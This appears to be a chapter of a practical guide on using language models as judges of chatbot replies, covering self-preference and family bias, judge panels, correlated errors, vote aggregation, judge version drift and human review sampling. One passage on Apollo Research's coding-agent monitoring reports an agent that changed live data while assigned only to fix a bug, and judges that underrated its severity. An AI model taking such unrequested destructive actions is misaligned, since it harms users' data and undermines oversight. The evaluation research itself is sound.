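| Judge size (parameters) | Questions | Preference for own wrong answer | Remaining self-preference |
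|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 173 | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| 7 billion | 111 | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| 14 billion | 70 | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| 32 billion | 66 | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| 72 billion | 50 | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

The researchers also ran a version of the control that used only answers with the same mistake as the judge's, and got similar though less precise results across their experiments. This makes it less likely that the trend arises because larger models are more convinced by their own mistakes. However, the models are old, and the trend was less regular in mathematics and coding.

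### Eight judges from 2026

The best evidence on recent models comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that American doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one. The average places in the table are calculated from the paper's win rates and rank differences.

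| Judge | Place it gives its own answers | Place other judges give them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

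Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The two Qwen models did so even though they ranked their own answers near the bottom, so their bias would not have shown up in a count of wins. Claude Opus 5 raised its own answers by 0.97 places, but its bias may be larger, because the other judges already ranked its answers second on average and it could raise them by only about one place.

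Ansari and colleagues haven't yet completed their comparison with doctors' verdicts, so GPT-5.6 Sol might be right about some of the answers it ranks higher than the other judges do. But it would have to be right very often to justify a gap of three places. The bias was about half as large in a second test, in which the models interviewed simulated patients and ranked the conversations.

### Relatives, pupils and search engines

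Ansari and colleagues also found that judges placed answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average includes the model that wrote each answer, so it doesn't isolate its sibling's preference. But if the sibling had ranked the answers as outsiders did, the family average would have been only about 0.6. Both averages can hold only if the sibling ranked the answers about 1.2 places higher than outsiders did, and the model that wrote them about 1.4 places higher. So on these questions, using GPT-5.6 Terra instead of GPT-5.6 Sol to judge Sol's answers would probably have done little to remove the bias.

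The evidence for judges that handle images is thinner. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), nine of 12 scores between different Qwen-based models leaned towards the related model. If each score were a coin toss, nine or more would lean that way about 7 percent of the time.

A judge may also favour a model because of its training data. Developers often train a new model on text that a stronger model wrote, and a judge may then favour the new model because it has picked up the judge's habits. Dawei Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. According to Tech Times, it can arise when the judge wrote the training text, when either the judge or the model that wrote the text descends from the other, or when both belong to one family. The shop could cause this without noticing if it trained one developer's open model on sample replies written by another developer's model.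 The second developer's judge might then favour the trained model, and the developers' names would not reveal the connection.

An LLM judge can favour a system even when that system doesn't write text. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), by Krisztian Balog, Donald Metzler and Zhen Qin of Google DeepMind, reports that LLM judges significantly favoured LLM-based rankers, which decide the order in which documents appear in search results. A likely reason is that the ranker and the judge make similar mistakes about which documents are relevant. A preliminary test found no sign that judges were biased against AI-written documents. The result concerns LLMs in general, so it doesn't show that a judge prefers rankers from its own developer.

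Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, trained models to have different characters and had them score the same stories. A judge's character affected its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or family. Judges were also no better at recognising a writer's character when the writer came from their own family. This suggests that the choice of judge can matter a good deal even where family preference is weak, because a judge with unusual tastes applies them to all the work it scores.

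### Why the estimates differ so much

A model's preference for its own output depends partly on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked down its own answers to the general requests that Yang and colleagues used, but it was 1.78 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from an unrelated model. On HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, its ratio was 0.93, close to the neutral value of 1. The real HealthBench figure may be higher, because Pombal and colleagues treated the majority verdict of five judges as correct, and Claude was one of the five.

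The apparent size of the preference also depends on whether it is measured by score or by rank. GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own answers only 0.32 points higher than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet it ranked them almost three places higher. Several of the eight models wrote answers of similar quality, so a small preference could move an answer up several places. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did but still ranked them above 94 percent of competing answers, presumably because it scores all models harshly.

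Unstable verdicts can hide a preference. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, 55 percent of verdicts changed when the answers swapped places, and the researchers counted those pairs as ties. Among the remaining pairs, the average family effect was 21.1 points, compared with 6.7 when ties were included. The higher figure isn't a better estimate, because some judges contributed many more stable pairs than others, but it suggests that the lower one understates how much stable verdicts favour models from the judge's own family.

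Google's claim therefore holds for many judges, including all eight in the medical study. But no single figure describes the bias, and some judges underrate themselves on some tasks.

### Testing a product with its developer's judge

The risk is greatest when a firm compares suppliers. Suppose the shop is choosing between a chatbot built on GPT and one built on Claude, and a GPT judge scores the GPT chatbot 3 points higher. Awuni and colleagues measured family effects of 3 to 8 points, so the choice of judge could account for the whole lead. Comparing two versions of the GPT chatbot is safer because the judge is from the same family as both, though it may still favour the version closer to itself.

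Sharing a model family with the judge matters less if the shop only wants to know how many bad replies its own chatbot sends and staff have labelled a sample of the chatbot's replies. The judge's true negative rate on that sample already reflects any leniency towards its own model family. The shop has to measure that rate again if it switches the chatbot to another developer's model.

Choosing a judge from another family is the most direct remedy, and a sensible default when an equally accurate one is available. It removes the known family tie but not hidden ties that come from training data. When the candidates are GPT and Claude chatbots, the judge has to come from a third family, since replacing a GPT judge with a Claude judge would only reverse the bias. A less accurate judge from another family may do more harm than good. If a related judge catches 80 percent of bad replies and an unrelated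 one catches 50 percent, the shop should keep the related judge for screening replies and use other evidence to compare suppliers. Some firms instead use a panel of judges from several families.

Hiding authorship is easy but leaves most of the bias in place. Judges in the medical study didn't see names in the main test. When Ansari and colleagues added the names for 200 of the questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. In the story experiment, however, stating authorship increased the bias. Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model, whether or not this was true. The same selections scored about 0.4 points higher on a 7-point scale when labeled as the judge's own, and the difference was in that direction for all ten judges. The two studies may differ because a model can't always identify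 its own product name, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. A firm should therefore remove such labels and avoid asking a model to grade a reply in the same conversation where it wrote that reply.

Changes to the prompt have had mixed results. Ansari and colleagues found about the same bias with a rubric as without one, and Pombal and colleagues found bias even when a program could check the requirements. In tests by Roytburg and colleagues, asking the judge to reason before its verdict sometimes reduced self-preference and sometimes increased it. Yang and colleagues' majority vote over five criteria reduced the bias of four models by an average of 31.5 percent. Most of that reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9 percent. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explores changing the style of the answers. This makes sense if familiar wording causes the preference, but the judge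 then evaluates a reply slightly different from the one customers will see.

The shop can also measure the bias. It collects bad replies from its own chatbot and from one built on an unrelated model, has staff confirm they are bad, and compares how many of each the judge passes. The two sets should contain similar kinds of error, or the judge may pass more of one set only because its errors are harder to spot. With 100 bad replies from each chatbot, the margin of error for the difference can reach 14 points, so the test would detect a very large bias but could easily miss one of 5 points. For a close decision between two suppliers, it would be better for staff to compare the replies directly.

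## Combining several judge models

Google's other way to avoid relying on a single judge is to use an ensemble, in which two or more different models assess each output. According to Lagonsin, Google says that consensus between the models can help a team notice, without immediate human review, when scores diverge and evaluation gets worse. The shop could have a GPT model and a Claude model check the kettle reply, then look at it more closely if they disagree. Using models from different developers also reduces the effect of any preference that one judge has for its own model family.

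### Averages, majorities and vetoes

When judges give numerical scores, a team can average them. This reduces random error, and if one judge is too strict and another too lenient, their biases partly cancel. The team should also keep the individual scores, because averaging hides disagreement. Scores of 1 and 5 have the same average as two scores of 3.

For PASS or FAIL verdicts, the usual rule is a majority vote. Suppose three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least two are right is

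$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

so the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. This gain depends on the judges being about equally good. If one judge is right 90 percent of the time and the other two 70 percent, the majority is right 86.8 percent of the time, and the team would do better to use the best judge alone.

Under a single-veto rule, an answer passes only if every judge passes it. The table compares the rules for three independent judges that each catch 25 percent of bad answers and wrongly reject 4 percent of good ones.

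| Rule | Bad answers caught | Good answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 25% | 4% |
| Majority of three | 16% | 0.5% |
| Single veto | 58% | 12% |

A majority vote of three lenient judges is more lenient than a single judge, because two of them have to notice an error that each usually misses. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* explains that the Singapore researchers found majority voting helped only marginally and proposed a veto by a minority of judges instead.

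Letting a single judge veto an answer makes sense when passing a bad answer does more harm than rejecting a good one. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested this rule on 492 database queries written by language models. They determined which queries were correct by running them on ten test databases, then had committees of one to six open models check them. Small committees of strong models passed fewer wrong queries than single judges and still accepted many correct ones, but the results depended heavily on which models were on the committee. MagicSchool, which had too many false alarms, uses the opposite rule and counts a failure only when every run fails.

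### Shared errors

The calculations above assume that judges make their mistakes independently. In practice, developers train models on similar data with similar methods, so an error that fools one judge often fools another. If *n* equally reliable judges have an average error correlation of *r*, averaging them reduces the variance of their error only as much as this number of independent judges would:

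$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Five judges with an error correlation (*r*) of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. Adding more judges can't raise this effective number above 1/*r*, or about 1.7. The effective number measures how much independent information a panel provides, but it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges labelled how pairs of statements relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Each of the three tests had 1,000 items. For each item, 100 people gave a label, and Kohli took the most common one as correct.

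*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested a panel of newer models on pairs of chatbot answers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The table shows the results of both studies.

| Panel and test | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority vote | Single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% (best) |
| Kohli, SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% (best) |
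| Kohli, AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% (best) |
| Hossain, RewardBench | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 92% (average) |
| Hossain, PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% | 71% (average) |

On MNLI, Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent accuracy by majority vote, but the panel reached only 72 percent. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong. Some of these mistakes may be defensible readings, since people also disagreed about many items. But human disagreement explained only 7 to 14 percent of the gap, depending on how finely Kohli grouped the items.

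In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the more accurate judges shared more of their errors. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of only 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, but they were right only 63 percent of the time. The three leading models are from different developers, yet on RewardBench all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

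Mistakes in the reference labels could account for some of this correlation, because good judges will all seem wrong when the label is wrong. If 3 percent of the labels were wrong and the judges otherwise made independent mistakes on 5 percent of items, their errors would appear to have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation among the small models, but those models make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels matter much less.

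Shared errors also affect comparisons between chatbots. If ten judges each vote on the same 100 pairs of replies, the team has 1,000 votes but only 100 independent data points. In one set of tests, Hossain and colleagues found a statistically significant winner in 79 percent of samples when they treated every vote as independent, and in 52 percent when they counted each pair once.

### Choosing the panel

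The original case for panels rested on cost as much as accuracy. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a panel of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. For factual questions, each judge decided whether an answer contained the reference answer, and the panel took the most common verdict. The table shows each judge's agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa.

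| Question set | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three question sets and cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo. But the comparison depended on the prompt, since telling GPT-4 not to overthink the task raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel was hardly better than its best member, and on HotpotQA it was slightly worse. It still had an advantage over picking one small model, because the best member varied between question sets and a team may not know in advance which one to choose.

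Running the same model several times is a poor substitute for a panel of different models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) audited eight judges: four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax. On deliberately misleading answer pairs, repeated runs of a Qwen3 judge had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so five runs were equivalent to barely more than one independent run. For MiniMax, the correlations were 0.66 to 0.71, and five runs were equivalent to about 1.3 or 1.4 independent runs.

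The audit found that voting helps little because the judges' errors are correlated. Predictions of the panels' accuracy from a formula assuming independence were off by a median of 8 to 9 percentage points, while those from a formula that included the correlation were off by less than 1. Panels of different models also fell short of what independent judges would achieve. The audit's example of the smallest Qwen3 judge is weaker evidence and is misleading. That judge was right 46.3 percent of the time alone, 47.5 percent with three votes and 48.2 percent with five, but a judge that is wrong more often than right should get worse when independent votes are added.

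For numerical scores, Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared averaging ratings from different models with averaging repeated ratings from one model. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, had 16 models rate, from 1 to 10, the severity of failures in 2,904 records of AI coding sessions. Averaging across models consistently worked better. Repeated ratings cancel a judge's random variation but not its overall strictness or leniency, while different judges' biases can offset each other.

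Combining judges gave modest gains over the best single judge. GPT-5.5 alone missed the reference score by 0.90 points on average. Adding Claude Opus 4.8 reduced the error to 0.85, and then adding Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced it to 0.82. Apollo used the same data to pick these combinations and to measure them, so the gains would probably be smaller on new records.

Averaging also can't correct an error that every judge makes in the same direction. In one case, an agent assigned to fix a bug also ran a program that changed live data. The reference severity was 8, but the seven judge scores that Apollo gives ranged from 2 to 7, so no average of them could reach 8. The reference scores come from a pipeline of several language models, which Apollo adjusted until it matched staff judgments in 99 of 100 cases. A panel of models may therefore match the reference partly because it resembles the pipeline.

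A weaker model can be the better addition to a panel if it makes different mistakes from the other judges. Chao Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges supplied only about two effective votes. They then replaced at most two members of panels made up of the five or seven most accurate judges. The best replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, yet the new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate, and their errors were 25 to 56 percent more diverse on the study's own measure. But the researchers needed human labels to find these replacements.

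### Discounting judges that agree too often

Amazon researchers have developed a way to adjust for shared errors without human labels. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a statistical model from physics with a term for each judge and each pair of judges. The pair terms capture how much more often two judges agree than their individual voting patterns would predict. The software estimates the correct label for each item from the votes, uses those labels to estimate how reliable and how closely linked the judges are, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

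The simpler version produces a weighted vote that gives less weight to judges that duplicate one another. The more complex version lets the links between judges differ for good and bad replies. Suppose judges B and C usually agree on bad replies but disagree on good ones. If A rejects a reply and B and C both pass it, a majority vote would pass it. But agreement between B and C is a sign that the reply is bad, so the method may reject it.

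*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, an August 2026 Amazon Science article about the method, gives these accuracies for a panel of ten judges.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Best version of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a passage relevant to a question? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Is a summary correct? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

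The article reports a relative improvement of 9 to 14 percent over the weighted vote, which is 7 to 10 percentage points. Plain voting scored only 56.1 percent on the summaries, little better than guessing, since about half of them were correct. The same rule had scored 60 percent in an earlier test with only six judges.

These gains are much larger than those in other studies. Kohli tested established vote-weighting methods, which don't model links between judges, and they closed at most 11 percent of the gap to independent voting. Hossain and colleagues did account for correlation when choosing which majority verdicts to trust, but found no improvement over plain majority on eight collections of factual claims. The Amazon method also needs a lot of data to estimate the links between judges, and the six-judge tests used 1,000 to 3,000 items per task. Because the method learns only from votes,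 it has no outside evidence against an error that nearly all the judges share. A team that wants to use it should first check that it beats a plain majority on about a hundred labelled replies.

Choosing judges from different developers helps less than one might expect. On Balasubramanian and colleagues' relevance task, the average link between judges from the same developer was 0.40 to 0.48, compared with 0.38 for judges from different developers. On summaries, the link between two DeepSeek judges was slightly weaker than the link between judges from different developers.

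### What agreement and disagreement reveal

Google's advice works better when judges disagree than when they agree. Suppose the shop sends 1,000 replies, 100 of them bad, to two judges that each catch 25 percent of bad replies and wrongly reject 4 percent of good ones. The table shows the verdicts when the judges' errors are independent and when they have a correlation of 0.6.

| Verdicts | Independent: bad | Independent: good | Correlated: bad | Correlated: good |
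|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 56 | 829 | 68 | 850 |
| They disagree | 38 | 69 | 15 | 28 |
| Both reject | 6 | 1 | 18 | 22 |

When the judges disagree, about 35 percent of the replies are bad, compared with 10 percent overall, so a split verdict is a good reason to check the reply. This is true whether the judges' errors are independent or correlated. But correlated errors make splits rarer and let more bad replies pass both judges. With correlated errors, 68 of the 100 bad replies pass both and are not flagged. In the Singapore study, more than a quarter of the invalid comments passed all 14 judges. If the judges had been independent and each had missed 75 percent of the invalid comments, only about 2 percent would have passed all 14.

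Judges can agree more often without their verdicts getting better. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify the rubrics of three evaluation tasks without seeing any human labels, then gave the clarified rubrics to five judges. The judges agreed with each other more often, but their agreement with people did not increase. A team that rewrote its rubric until its two judges agreed could therefore wrongly believe it had fixed the problem.

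Tracking how often two judges disagree can show that one of them has changed. It won't show a decline that affects both, such as when neither detects a new kind of chatbot error. A rise in disagreement also doesn't show which judge is wrong, or whether the chatbot has started to receive harder questions.

### When a judge model changes

A provider can replace the model behind a judge, as happened at MagicSchool. The shop would see only a change in its scores and might blame the chatbot. A newer judge isn't always better. In the audit by Yang, Hou and Yang, no MiniMax release was significantly more accurate than the one before it.

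*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) studied three updates of open models by having the old and new versions score the same research proposals. It found three kinds of change, which need different remedies.

| Update | What changed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Mostly the level: scores became more lenient | Recalibrate the scores |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | The order: proposals traded places | Rescore everything or keep the old version |
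| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | The range: 93% of proposals got the same score | Don't use the new version |

The Mistral judge still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal, so someone reading a few of them might not have noticed the problem. The update also replaced 59 percent of the proposals in the top 30 percent. Much of that turnover was noise, because rerunning the same version also changes the selection, and the update added only 14 percentage points to the turnover. On code reviews, the new Mistral version could still tell good work from bad, so a team has to test an update on its own material.

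Regularly rescoring a fixed set of old replies can detect such changes. Suppose the shop's pass rate drops from 94 to 88 percent. If the judge's verdicts on the fixed set stay the same, the judge hasn't noticeably changed, and the shop should look at the chatbot or its customers' questions. If those verdicts have shifted too, the judge has changed, because the old replies are the same as before. Human labels on the set then show whether the new verdicts are better or worse. People label the set only once, so this check also works without immediate human review.

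Frequent checks create a risk of false alarms. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, shows that a common method, running a standard significance test after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75 percent of simulated streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets. After each rescored item, the software calculates the gap *g* between the judge's score and the human one, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. To test whether the judge has become more lenient, it multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by

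$$1 + \lambda\,(g - q_0)$$

where *q*₀ is the average gap before monitoring began and λ is a stake chosen before the new score arrives. If the judge hasn't changed, this factor averages 1 and the total has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 40 is then at most 1 in 40, however often the team looks. A second total tests for greater strictness, so the overall risk of a false alarm is at most 5 percent.

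In simulations with real judges, the method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs, although the switch moved scores by only 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a stricter prompt caused the change, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. These runs cover only two kinds of change, and a judge could still change on a type of reply that the fixed set doesn't contain.

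The fixed set doesn't have to be large. Zhang and Yang used 48 proposals and about 200 judge calls to distinguish their three kinds of change, and they recommend a larger check when the result is close. When they replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, scores became stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the 48 proposals but by 0.73 on a larger collection, so a small set can detect a shift and still underestimate it. If a provider offers dated versions of a model, the shop should choose one and rerun the fixed set before switching to the next.

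### Which replies to send to people

A sensible rule for the shop is to have staff read every reply that either judge rejects, plus a random sample of those that both pass. With the correlated judges in the example, at least one judge rejects 82 of 1,000 replies, and 32 or 33 of those 82 are bad. A random sample of 50 from the other 918 would contain about four bad replies, from which the shop could roughly estimate how many still reach customers.

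At one minute per reply, staff would spend a little over two hours on these 132 replies, compared with almost 17 hours for all 1,000. Having two judges check all 1,000 replies would cost much less than the staff time: between $0.30 and $10 at the prices given earlier for 1,000-token prompts, plus a charge for their output. The shop can save some of that by skipping the second judge when the first rejects a reply, since the reply then goes to a person anyway.

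Longer material costs more to judge. Apollo Research paid about $0.42 per coding session for Claude Opus 4.8 alone and $0.89 for a panel of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A pair of cheap models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano, cost $0.044 per session. For many teams, a cheap pair and more human labels will be a better use of money than a third expensive judge.

People should keep reviewing a sample even after the judges have done well. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues against the common practice of comparing a judge with people once, finding high agreement and then dropping the human reviews. In a study of empathic communication that it cites, agreement between experts and models, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 criteria. The shop should therefore sample more heavily where its judges have done worst, such as on postage and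 other details of the returns policy, and weight the results to correct for this when it estimates the overall error rate.
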